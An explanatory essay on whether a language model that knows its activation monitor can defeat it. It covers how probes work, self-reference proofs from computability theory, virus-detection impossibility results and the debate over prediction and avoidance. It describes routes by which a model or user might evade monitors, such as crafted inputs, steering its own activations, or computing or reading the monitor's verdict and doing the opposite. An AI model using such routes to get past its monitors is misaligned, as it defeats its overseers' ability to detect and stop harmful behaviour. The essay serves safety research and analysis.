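# Can an AI model that knows its activation monitor defeat it?

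## What an activation monitor is and what it means to know one

An activation monitor is a program that reads the internal states of a neural network and raises an alarm when they look dangerous. Here, the networks are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The dangers range from a user seeking help with a cyberattack to a model deceiving the people it works for. The most common activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states.

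AI companies were using probes in production in 2026. Google DeepMind runs them on its Gemini models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations of two of the company's models as they generate text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a probe screened every exchange in a month of live traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These documents are public, so a model may learn a good deal from its training data about the kind of monitor used on it.

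Experiments can measure whether models sometimes get past their monitors, but whether a model that knows its monitor must be able to defeat it is closer to a question for mathematical proof. The strength of any such proof would depend on how well its terms are defined.

### From activations to a verdict

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of typically thousands of numbers for that token, called the layer's activation. The next layer builds on that list, and the last layer's numbers determine which token the model is likely to write next. Training determines what the numbers represent, and nobody assigns a meaning to any one of them.

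A probe takes little compute to run because it reuses activations the model has already computed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at the same monitoring task, using about a millionth of the compute.

To build a probe, a developer collects examples labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits a classifier to them. In a linear probe the classifier is a weighted sum. If the activation is a list of *d* numbers, a₁ to a_d, the score is

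w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses this form and flags any token whose score is above zero. Other developers keep an adjustable threshold, written τ, and raise an alarm when the score is above τ. Since a text has many tokens, the monitor also needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest rule in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, is the average over all tokens, though the same team got better results on very long texts with rules that pick out the highest-scoring stretch.

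Suppose a layer produces two numbers, a₁ and a₂, for each input. Training gives the probe the weights 2 and −1, no constant, and a threshold of 1. The score is then 2a₁ − a₂.

| Input (invented) | Activation | Score | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to break into a server | (3, 1) | 5 | alarm | correct |
| Question about a recipe | (1, 2) | 0 | no alarm | correct |
| Question about a famous past break-in | (2, 2) | 2 | alarm | false alarm |
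| Harmful request in unfamiliar wording | (1, 1.5) | 0.5 | no alarm | miss |

Raising the threshold to 2 removes the false alarm but not the miss, and lowering it to 0.4 does the reverse. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the harmless question about the past break-in scores higher than the oddly worded harmful request. Fixing both errors would require different weights or a different layer.

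### Misses, false alarms and their rates

The miss rate is the share of bad cases that pass without an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set one off. The two rates have different denominators, so when nearly all traffic is harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce ten thousand.

Developers therefore set thresholds mainly to limit false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimizing a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss. A false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity, like the one in the third row of the table, counted less than a miss. The probe they selected for further study raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attack prompts.

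Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a monitor has many chances to err as an agent works through a task. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A monitor can also rank cases well but miss unsafe ones at its alarm threshold. One of Gao's monitors scored a randomly chosen unsafe attempt above a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time, but at the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

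Every monitor in use makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to cause them, so a single miss doesn't amount to defeat in practice. A monitor is defeated in practice when someone, or the model itself, can cause misses more or less at will. The arguments from logic require much less, only one wrong verdict that no adjustment to that particular monitor could have been certain to prevent. A proof that such a verdict exists may therefore leave open whether the monitor can be defeated in practice.

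### Notation

The input x is everything the model has received by the time the monitor reads its activation, including the model's own earlier output. The model computes the activation a(x) from x, and the monitor M turns that activation into a verdict M(a(x)), which is either alarm or no alarm.

Once the model's weights are fixed, the input x determines the activations a(x). Many models choose their next token partly at random, but the notation still works if the random seed is counted as part of the input, as Mahran (2026) does in *What Lies Beyond Perception*.

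Therefore, a(x) contains no information that was not already in x. Gao concludes that an observer with the whole input, the model's weights and unlimited computing power could do at least as well as any probe. A probe is convenient because the model has already turned a long text into numbers that a simple formula can sort.

M therefore also gives the same verdict to any two inputs that produce the same activation. Even when the activations differ, the probe may give them the same score, as it does for (3, 1) and (4, 3) in the example above, which both score 5. A *cell* is a set of states or inputs that a given monitor cannot distinguish. Mahran gives a short proof that anything an observer computes from its observations, including a monitor's flag, must be the same throughout a cell.

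### Forecasting and watching

Activation monitors differ in what they are meant to detect. Some probes classify the input. For example, Kramár and colleagues use probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Other probes predict what the model will do, and for these it matters a great deal how far ahead the prediction must reach.

A *forecasting monitor* must predict, before a program runs, whether it will ever misbehave. A *runtime monitor* watches the program as it runs and intervenes when a listed event is about to occur. Computer scientists made a similar distinction decades ago between detecting a virus by its appearance (reading the code) and by its behaviour (running it).

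OpenAI's runtime monitor for GPT-5.6 uses classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The classifiers predict only a short way ahead, and the second check tests their prediction before the system decides whether to block the answer. Gao studied a monitor that had to predict further ahead. It read an agent's activations just after the agent had taken in a document with a planted instruction, and had to predict whether the agent would go on to obey it. Even this is much easier than predicting what a program will ever do, and the classical impossibility proofs depend largely on that unlimited time horizon.

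### Four ways to know a monitor

"The model knows its monitor" can mean at least four things.

A model may know only *that the monitor exists*. This is weak knowledge, but some tests have allowed attackers even less. In a study of probes on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic used attacks from people who neither knew the detection methods nor had access to them, and cautioned that probes might compare less well under direct attack.

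The model may know the *design*, meaning which layer the monitor reads, what type of probe it is, and what sort of examples it was trained on. The design doesn't include the weights or the threshold, so the model cannot calculate the monitor's output, though it might estimate it.

The model may have *a copy* of the monitor M, including every weight and the threshold. Anyone with a copy can compute M(a) for any activation a, but they still need the activation. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, so a copy is useful only with activations from the model it was made for.

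Knowing a monitor can also mean *receiving its verdicts*, with or without knowing how it produces them. OpenAI gave its outside testers live feedback on the labels its classifiers assigned, which real attackers do not get. A model can receive such feedback too. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which the feedback is a monitor's score, which the model tries to change.

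Research on adversarial examples, inputs built to fool an image classifier, uses a coarser scale. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out three levels: an adversary with zero knowledge is unaware of the detector, one with limited knowledge knows the detection scheme but not its parameters, and one with perfect knowledge knows both. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) groups the detector's architecture, training data and output under "perfect knowledge". That is reasonable when the adversary is a person who can run a copy of the detector on a computer and read its output. But a model under its own monitor may have some kinds of access without others. It could have the probe's weights somewhere in its text but be unable to apply them to its own activations when it needs to, or it could receive the probe's verdicts without ever seeing the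 weights.

### Inputs from outside, states from inside

Either a malicious user or the model itself might try to defeat an activation monitor. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a document on the safeguards for a later model, makes the same distinction between two pathways to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorized actions.

On the outside route, a person who knows the monitor chooses x. The model's weights stay fixed, so the person searches for an input that leads to the harmful result while keeping a(x) on the side of the threshold that the monitor doesn't flag. They can spend as long as they like on the search.

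On the inside route, the model changes its own activations. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) calls this "write" access, as opposed to the "read" access a model would need to report on its activations. In the paper's basic experiment, a model copies out a fixed sentence after being told to think, or not to think, about something unrelated, such as bread, while it writes. The monitors read activations only from the copied sentence, not from the instruction. The sentence is the same under both instructions, so any difference in the readings comes from what the model computes while writing it.

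The instruction is part of the input x, and x still determines the activation a(x). But the instruction only names a topic, and the model's own layers have to turn that topic into activations. Anything the model knows about its monitor must also be in its weights or its text, and the model has to use that knowledge during the same computation that the monitor reads. Further training can change the function a itself, so that the same x produces a different activation.

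An argument that holds for one route may fail for the other. Even if a person with a copy of the probe can find an input that fools it, that doesn't show that a model can steer its own internal states. A crafted input could also fool the probe when the model is bad at steering.

### "Every" and "some"

Two claims about defeat sound much alike:

- For every monitor, some model defeats it.
- Some model defeats every monitor.

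If a single model can defeat every monitor, then for each monitor there is a model that can defeat it. The reverse does not follow, because each monitor might require a different model.

3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) describes two theorems that differ in this way. Fred Cohen proved in 1987 that every virus detector gets some program wrong. His proof uses diagonalization to build a program that runs the detector on its own code and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. In 2000 David Chess and Steve White described one virus that no detector identifies perfectly. But their virus is a family of programs that produce one another, and a member that one detector misclassifies may be classified correctly by another.

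Proving that every possible monitor can be wrong requires a family of programs, because no single program with one fixed behaviour can make them all wrong. Suppose the question is whether a particular program ever misbehaves. If one monitor always raises the alarm and another never does, one of them must be right about that program, though neither is useful for other programs.

The order in which the monitor and the model are chosen therefore matters. The claim that every monitor has some model that defeats it is relevant when the developer settles on a monitor and a model is then built around it. If the model comes first and the developer can still choose the monitor, the claim doesn't rule out finding a monitor that works. In either case, the claim means only that a defeating model could exist, not that the model now answering users is one.

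### Three positions

On the first view, a model can use self-reference to defeat any monitor it knows. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) argues this for a monitor whose algorithm a regulator has published. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that a program can be written to use its own source code. The program can then work out what the monitor will report about it and choose its behaviour accordingly.

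Opponents answer that self-reference can be avoided. A program that consults its monitor needs the monitor's answer before it acts, and a real model may not be able to get it in time. If the monitor only watches for the bad act and doesn't try to predict it, the program may have no prediction to contradict.

The remaining view attributes the limit to missing information and computing power. On information, Mahran argues that a monitor fails where a dangerous state and a harmless one fall into the same cell, even if the model doesn't know the monitor exists.

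## The case that every known monitor can be contradicted

The argument from self-reference comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve. In this argument, a program works out the monitor's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. Kleene's recursion theorem allows the program to refer to itself. The halting problem and Rice's theorem show that one program can reliably establish very little about what another will do.

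### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program is text, so another program can take it as input. The halting problem is to write a program that takes any program and an input for it, and determines whether the given program would stop or run forever on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no such program exists.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, describes two natural ways to test whether a program will halt, neither of which always works. The first is to run the program and see whether it stops. This can never establish that a program runs forever, because a program that is still running after a million steps may stop on the next one. The second is to look for a repeated configuration, meaning the same memory contents at the same instruction. A deterministic machine that returns to an earlier configuration will loop forever, but a program can also run forever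 without repeating a configuration, for example by writing one more symbol into memory at every step.

Turing's proof covers every possible attempt. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, programs are numbered, and we suppose that some program computes h(x, y), which is 1 if program number x stops on input y and 0 if it doesn't. We can then write a program g that takes a number x, computes h(x, x), stops if the answer is 0 and loops forever if the answer is 1. Since g is a program, it has a number, say j. Now run g on j:

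- If g stops on j, then h(j, j) was 0, which means that program j does not stop on j. But program j is g.
- If g runs forever on j, then h(j, j) was 1, which means that program j does stop on j.

Both cases are contradictory, so no program computes h.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result from stopping to almost everything else a program might do. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program computes, not on its code, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. If we count a program's acts as part of its output, "will at some point do something forbidden" is such a property.

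Evans shows why, using viruses as the example. To find out whether a program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P and then infects a file if P finishes. Evans redirects everything P writes to a temporary copy of the file system, so the new program infects a real file if and only if P stops. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem. Without the redirection, P might infect files itself and never stop, and the detector would rightly report a virus.

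Rice's theorem limits predictions of behaviour across all programs. It does not prevent us from checking whether a program's text is shorter than a thousand characters, or from reading a model's internal state. Anyone with the model and the probe can compute the score that the probe gives to a particular activation.

### The recursion theorem

In the halting proof, somebody has to give g its own number as input. A program that contradicts its monitor while handling ordinary inputs has to get its own code some other way. Pasting the code into the program doesn't work, because the pasted text would have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

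Stephen Kleene solved this problem in 1938 with the recursion theorem. Suppose f(z, x) is any procedure that uses the text of a program, z, and an ordinary input, x. Then there is a program z that does exactly what f(z, x) does on every input x. A programmer can therefore write a procedure as if it had access to the finished program's own text, and some program will carry it out.

Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, points out that Kleene proved the theorem in the last two lines of a section of a short note. The proof needs one tool, a function S that fixes the first input of a program. If t is the text of a program with inputs y and x, then S(t, y) is the text of a program that has y built in and takes only x as input. Running S(t, y) on x gives the same result as running t on y and x. Producing S(t, y) is a mechanical edit, so a program can do it.

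1. Write a program e that takes two inputs, t and x. It computes S(t, t) and then carries out f(S(t, t), x).
2. Let z be S(e, e), which is the program e with its own text built in as the first input.
3. Running z on x is therefore the same as running e on e and x.
4. By step 1, that gives f(S(e, e), x), which is f(z, x).

The program z avoids infinite nesting because it contains the text of e but not its own text, which it reconstructs when it runs. If f prints z, then z is a program that prints its own code, and Moschovakis obtains a self-reproducing Turing machine in much this way. The proof still strikes many people as a trick. The logician Robert Soare, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called it "very short but mysterious". When students asked Kleene how he had found it, he said he just "fiddled around" with the properties of S.

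### The contradicting program

Let D be any forecasting monitor that always answers. Given the text of a program p, it returns a verdict D(p), either alarm or no alarm. The verdict is correct if D raises the alarm exactly when p will at some point commit a bad act. Let B be one bad act and G one harmless behaviour, such as stopping at once.

Let f(z, x) be the procedure that computes D(z), then does G if the verdict is alarm and B if it is no alarm. This procedure is computable because D always returns a verdict. By the recursion theorem, some program c behaves as f(c, x) on every input x. So c computes D's verdict on c and does the opposite of what D predicts.

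| D's verdict on c | What c does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | G, the harmless behaviour | false alarm |
| no alarm | B, the bad act | miss |

There is no third row because D always returns an answer. If D ran forever on some programs, c might wait forever for D's output. It would then do nothing bad, and D would have given no answer rather than a wrong one.

The proof assumes nothing about how D works. D might analyse the code of c, run it for a year in a sealed environment, or simulate a neural network and apply a probe to every layer. The proof also covers a fixed combination of a hundred monitors, because the combination is one program that returns one verdict.

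Correcting the monitor afterwards doesn't help for long. A developer who finds c can add it to a list of exceptions, and the new monitor D′ will be right about c, which still runs the old D. But D′ also always gives an answer, so some other program contradicts it. Moschovakis states the recursion theorem in a form that gives a single procedure for turning the text of any monitor into the text of a program that contradicts it.

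The proof doesn't require anyone to know D either, so a contradicting program exists even for a secret monitor, as long as the monitor is a program. But writing c requires a copy of D, one of the kinds of knowledge set out earlier, because c contains D's text. Receiving D's verdict before acting would also be enough to contradict D, without a copy.

A variant comes closer to the situation of a language model, whose behaviour depends on its input. Suppose the monitor D takes a program p and an input x, and returns a forecast D(p, x) of what p will do on x. Define f(z, x) as the procedure that treats x as the text of a monitor, runs that monitor on the pair (z, x), and does the opposite of its forecast. The recursion theorem then gives a single program u that does on every input x what f(u, x) does. Any monitor D is therefore wrong about what u will do when u's input is D's own text. Unlike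 c, u doesn't have to be rewritten for each monitor. It resembles a trained model whose prompt contains a description of its monitor, although D may be right about u on every other input.

### Viruses that consult their detectors

Fred Cohen's proof that every virus detector gets some program wrong has the same form. His program corresponds to c, and infection is the bad act. The program spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless and infects nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus, so either classification is wrong. The proof is usually cited to Cohen's 1987 article in *Computers & Security*, but it already appears in Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*.

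Cohen's program refers to itself by name, but Cohen doesn't explain how it gets its own text. The recursion theorem shows that a program can do this. Evans similarly points out that a careful proof about the halting problem has to construct the contradicting program, rather than assume it can exist as an informal proof does.

Cohen applied the same reasoning to whether two variants of a program are equivalent. Each variant runs the comparison procedure on the pair. If the procedure finds them equivalent, they behave differently, and if it finds them different, they behave identically. So no procedure can always determine whether an altered program still behaves like the original.

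However, Cohen held that for any particular virus, some detection scheme could catch it. For example, a virus whose first line is always the same number is easy to spot, but an attacker who knows the scheme can change the number.

David Chess and Steve White showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) that even this is false if detection must be error-free. Their virus is a family of programs that produce one another. To detect it, an algorithm must stop on every program it receives and return "true" for every member of the family and for no other program.

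Every member of the family they constructed contains a replaceable test. A member applies its test to itself, stops if the result is "true", and otherwise spreads. When it spreads, it replaces the test with a randomly chosen program, so any program can become the test. For any proposed detector C, consider the version that uses C as its test. If C returns "true" for this version, the version stops without reproducing, so it is not a member and C has raised a false alarm. If C returns anything else, the version spreads, so it is a member and C has missed it. An appendix replaces the random choice with a family that goes through all possible programs in order.

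Chess and White also considered a looser standard that lets a detector report this virus in a program that carries a different one. The result still holds, because the program that C wrongly flags carries no virus at all.

They thought both results had little practical effect. They pointed out that no user would complain if a detector flagged a program that consults the detector and then stops, since such a program is so close to one that spreads. Every detector in wide use at the time falsely flagged an enormous number of possible programs, almost none of which would ever be on anyone's computer. In their view, a detector is acceptable if it catches every workable form of a virus and flags very few of the innocent programs that people actually have. They knew of no formal definition of this standard and suggested that theorists work on one.

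### Which error the monitor makes

The proof shows that D is wrong about c, but not whether the error is a miss or a false alarm. If D never misses, it cannot return "no alarm" for c, because c would then commit the bad act. So D raises the alarm, and c, which is built to contradict D, does something harmless.

Such monitors exist. The simplest flags everything, which makes it useless, but a monitor can also flag only the programs it cannot prove harmless. Compilers for many programming languages already do this for certain kinds of error. They reject any program whose data types they cannot verify, including some that would have run correctly. Programmers put up with this because they can usually rewrite the rejected code.

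A narrower rule would be to flag every program that consults the monitor. But c could consult D without containing a recognisable copy of it, by running a differently written program that returns the same verdicts. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can always tell whether a program contains such an equivalent, so the monitor would also have to flag programs that *might* be consulting it. On an office computer this would cause few false alarms, since hardly any ordinary software runs a virus scanner on itself. It could cause many more for an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, because it is harder to show that such an agent will never run a copy of its monitor.

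If D instead never flags a harmless program, it cannot flag c, because flagging c would make c harmless. D therefore lets c pass, and c commits the bad act.

This case explains a theorem in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, by Faruk Alpay and Hamdi Alakkad, which at first looks stronger than the result about c. They imagine a regulator who publishes an audit, a program m that passes or fails any program it is given. Their contradicting program uses m to audit itself. If m passes it, the program violates the regulator's real objective, and if m fails it, the program falls back on behaviour that is certain to pass. Alpay and Alakkad reason that m cannot fail this program, because it would then behave in a way that passes, so m must pass it and the program violates the objective. They present this as a formal version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure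 stops being good when people start aiming at it.

The theorem assumes that the audit always gives an answer and that its rules are deterministic and fully public. It also assumes that the audit is incomplete, meaning that some program violates the real objective but "might pass". If this means that some violating program does pass, the conclusion is already assumed and the recursion theorem adds nothing. The proof depends instead on any program with the fallback behaviour being certain to pass. But the audit judges a program's text, and it can fail a program that would have behaved well. For example, an audit that failed every program containing a recognisable copy of the audit would fail the program used in the proof, which would then behave harmlessly. The theorem therefore holds for audits that never raise a false alarm about a program with the fallback behaviour.

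Developers try hard to avoid false alarms, as the tenfold weight that Kramár and colleagues gave them shows. This brings real monitors somewhat closer to Alpay and Alakkad's assumption, but a low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic does not guarantee that no harmless program will ever set off an alarm. If programs that consult their monitor are rare, a developer can flag all the recognisable ones and hardly change the overall rate.

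Alpay and Alakkad suggest making such programs harder to write by using random audits or keeping part of the audit secret. Randomness alone does not make the forecast reliable. Suppose D flags c with probability q, using random bits that c cannot see. If c has D's text, it can compute q, then behave harmlessly when q is at least one half and commit the bad act otherwise. D's verdict is then wrong at least half the time. Again, a monitor can avoid the misses by flagging such a program every time.

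### All programs and one model

A question is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for every program, but particular cases may still be easy. The halting problem is undecidable, for example, yet a program consisting of one "print" instruction will clearly stop. Similarly, a developer uses an activation monitor on one model or a few, not on every possible program.

Evans adds that the theorems describe idealized machines with unlimited memory, while every real computer is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ configurations. If it is deterministic and takes more steps than that, it must have repeated a configuration, so it will never stop. In theory, we can therefore solve the halting problem for any real computer by simulating it for long enough. But 300 bits already give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable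 universe by the usual estimates. Brute force is logically possible, but it would take more computing power than anyone could have. The contradicting program is limited too, because it must finish computing D's verdict on the same kind of finite machine before it can act on that verdict.

The order in which the monitor and the model are chosen matters here too, because c is built for one particular D. If a developer trains a new probe for an existing model, D changes, and a model that somehow contained a working copy of the old probe would contradict the wrong monitor. The program u avoids this problem only because it receives the text of the current monitor as input. Neither construction works against a developer who replaces the monitor and keeps its text out of the model's input.

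The proof also doesn't show that training would ever produce a program like c or u, either of which would have to run a working monitor on a complete description of itself. Alpay and Alakkad also appeal to Lawvere's theorem, a general result about fixed points, to argue that any sufficiently expressive system allows self-reference. This argument doesn't establish that a neural network meets the theorem's conditions.

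### Supervisors for the supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no number of AI supervisors is enough, even if a second system supervises the first, a third supervises the second, and so on. A developer might try such a chain if a fixed monitor is bound to make mistakes.

The argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function Φ that turns the text of a system into the text of its next version. Φ must satisfy some conditions, chiefly that its effect depends only on what the system computes and that it turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Under these conditions, "the next version is safe if and only if this one is" is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine, for every system,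 whether it holds. Even someone who knew that the present version was safe would have no general method for establishing in advance that the next one will be safe.

Gumbau Mezquita then applies this to a tower of supervisors. To judge everything a general-purpose system might do, a supervisor must itself be general-purpose, meaning that it can run any program. The theorem also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself in the way just described. The result therefore applies to each level of the tower. Each added supervisor is another system whose future no general method can certify, and the one at the top has no supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker supervisor would not solve this, because it can examine only part of the behaviour of the system below, and a violation could occur in the rest. The paper applies this dilemma to several well-known proposals for overseeing advanced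 AI, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that every supervisor modifies itself. A supervisor may have to be general-purpose to judge a general-purpose system, but that doesn't mean it must rewrite its own code. If the developer freezes the top supervisor, whatever is true of it today will still be true tomorrow. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that persistence can be certified for a system that has stopped changing, and that exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though in the worst case the search would take impractically long. A probe with fixed weights is frozen in this way, so the regress can end there. The developer must still establish whether the frozen supervisor judges the system below it correctly, which is the original problem about D and c.

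Undecidability means that no method can determine, for every possible supervisor, whether it works. A developer needs to prove this for only one supervisor, which undecidability doesn't prevent.

Gumbau Mezquita considers verifiers that reject some safe systems, but concludes that they provide no grounds for trust. This is reasonable for the verifiers in that part of the paper, which see only how a system behaves on a finite list of inputs. A system that behaves well on those inputs could always behave badly on others, so a verifier with no other evidence could avoid approving unsafe systems only by approving nothing. A supervisor that reads the system's code has more evidence. It can approve only the systems it can prove safe, and people could trust its approvals even though it would reject many safe systems whose safety is hard to prove.

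An activation monitor usually comes with no such proof, and a probe is far too simple to represent everything a language model might do. In Gumbau Mezquita's dilemma, such a monitor is a weak supervisor, and the objection to it is that it has a blind spot. That objection doesn't depend on self-reference and would apply equally to a model that contained no information about its monitor.

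## The reply that the model must compute the verdict in time

The contradicting program c computes the monitor's verdict on c before acting, and the proof sets no limit on how long this may take. A real model can do only a limited amount of computation before each act. If it can't finish the monitor's calculation by then, it has no verdict to contradict. Philosophers argued over the same point in the 1960s, though mostly about people.

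### Scriven's argument

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) began with predictions that fail because people find out about them. For example, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, drives more carefully and doesn't have one. Scriven argued that keeping the prediction secret doesn't help if the person can work it out.

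Suppose a predictor uses some information to predict which of several options a person will choose, and the person wants above all to prove the prediction wrong. Scriven also assumes that the person knows this information and can work out everything it implies about the choice before having to choose. If the information implies that the person will take the first option, the person can draw the same conclusion and take another. So the information either contains something false or implies nothing about the choice, and the predictor cannot correctly infer the choice from it in either case.

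Expecting the trick and reversing the forecast, even several times, doesn't help the predictor, because the person duplicates whatever forecast the predictor finally settles on. The argument also applies to computers, since, as Scriven pointed out, a programmer could easily give one the same aim and the same information.

The avoider (here, the model) needs a copy of the predictor's (the monitor's) method and data, and enough computing power to run the method before the deadline. Scriven accepted that a predictor with data or skills unknown to the avoider could succeed as long as they stayed unknown. He advised such a predictor to save these data or skills for when the gain was very large, because acting on a prediction tends to reveal that the predictor knows more than the avoider thought.

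### The compatibility premise

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument needs an unstated premise. Scriven gives the avoider enough time to duplicate the predictor's calculation. But the argument can show that a choice is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor has enough time as well. Otherwise the prediction may have failed only because this predictor ran out of time.

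The predictor has to follow the avoider's calculations, because the avoider's choice depends on them, and the avoider has to follow the predictor's. Lewis and Richardson found no reason to accept the assumption that both can finish their calculations when they face each other, which they call the Compatibility Premise.

Suppose the predictor can take p steps and the avoider q steps, and both use all of them. The predictor needs at least one step more than the avoider uses, and the avoider needs at least one step more than the predictor uses. For both to finish, we would need

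p ≥ q + 1 and q ≥ p + 1.

Together these give p ≥ p + 2, which no number satisfies.

| Predictor's steps | Avoider's steps | Who finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | the predictor | correct prediction |
| 100 | 101 | the avoider | the predictor has to guess, and the avoider contradicts the guess |
| 100 | 100 | neither | one guess against another |

With other numbers, both could finish in time. For example, 20 steps would be enough for both if each side needed only half the other's steps plus ten. But then a predictor with perfect information and flawless calculation would make a prediction that the avoider would prove false. Lewis and Richardson thought this consequence was itself a good reason to reject the premise.

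Lewis and Richardson also explained why the premise is easy to miss. Against any given avoider, some predictor has enough steps, and against any given predictor, some avoider has enough. Summarizing this as "both can do enough" wrongly suggests that both could do enough against each other. They accepted that every predictor has some avoider that it cannot predict, but denied that Scriven had found one avoider that no predictor can predict.

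The program c corresponds to the avoider in the second row of the table. Its monitor D always answers after a finite number of steps, and c can run for more. D can't simulate c all the way to its act, because c runs D on c, so the simulation would contain D simulating c, and so on without end. D has to stop the simulation early and answer on incomplete evidence, which Lewis and Richardson call guessing.

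### An avoider with no deadline

Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider who can delay the choice for as long as necessary. It waits until it has either duplicated the prediction or found that the predictor cannot finish. No finite predictor could beat this avoider, since the avoider can always calculate more.

Lewis and Richardson were willing to grant an avoider any limit on its calculation, however high, but not unlimited calculation. If the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor. Each then waits for the other, and if they cannot both finish, both calculate forever. An unlimited avoider would therefore have to be capable of endless calculation, which Lewis and Richardson did not think possible even in principle.

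The program u, which contradicts any monitor whose text it receives, is an avoider of this kind because it waits for the monitor's answer however long that takes. If the monitor works by simulating u until u halts, both programs run forever. Computability theory allows such a program because its idealized machines have no deadlines, but no physical computer can run it against every monitor.

A model that intends harm also takes a risk by calculating the verdict before it acts. If it takes too long, a developer can shut it down before it does the harm.

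### Predictors inside and outside the system

A system can sometimes defeat a predictor without computing the prediction itself. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a machine with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. At 11:59, a superintelligent predictor has to press a red or a blue button to show which bulb it expects to light. A simple circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb. The predictor is always wrong, even with unlimited computing power, although the circuit does almost no calculation.

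*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) expresses such cases as equations. Let the prediction P and the action A each be 0 or 1. The prediction succeeds if P = A, but the machine makes A = 1 − P. Both equations hold only when P = ½, which is not allowed. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the action will be 1. But if the predictor printed 1 instead, the machine would do 0.

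Rummens and Cuypers conclude that the difficulty arises because the predictor is *embedded* in the system it predicts, so its prediction can influence what happens next. An *external* predictor stands outside the system, and nothing inside can react to its prediction. It could work out from the initial state and the laws of nature both which button the embedded predictor will press and which bulb will light. On this view, the information does imply a true prediction, contrary to what Scriven said, but the embedded predictor cannot announce it without making it false.

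Rummens and Cuypers present this as a reply to Lewis and Richardson, who had treated the problem as a question of who can calculate enough. The reply works if the avoider receives the prediction and has time to react. If the avoider has to work out the prediction itself, speed matters again. Rummens and Cuypers accept that when two finite systems keep recalculating in response to each other, the winner depends on the details of the machinery. To guarantee that the prediction fails, they stipulate that the avoider is faster.

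A developer can decide whether the model sees the monitor's verdicts before it acts. If it does, contradicting a verdict takes very little computation, however much went into producing it. If the verdicts go to a log that the model never reads, the model has to duplicate the monitor's calculation to contradict them.

The monitor is still embedded, since it runs on physical computers in the same world as the model. But Rummens and Cuypers point out that embedded predictions often succeed. An astronomer who calculates Jupiter's orbit exerts some gravitational pull on the planet, but far too little to matter. A monitor whose verdicts never reach the model is in a similar position, at least until someone acts on a verdict and the model notices.

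### Gijsbers and the halting problem

Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács summarises, thinks that a predictor fails because the machine it predicts can compute the prediction, whether the predictor is embedded in the universe or external to it. Even an external predictor has to arrive at its prediction somehow. If it uses an algorithm that a machine inside the universe can also run, the machine can compute the prediction and do the opposite.

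Gijsbers traces this failure to Turing's proof about the halting problem, with the avoider in the role of the program g. The argument's only assumption about the physical world is that the system can run the prediction algorithm.

According to Takács, who sides with Gijsbers, Rummens replied in 2024 that this is an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst agrees with Rummens and Cuypers that the paradox arises only if the predictor is embedded, but argues that this doesn't explain why such a predictor has to fail.

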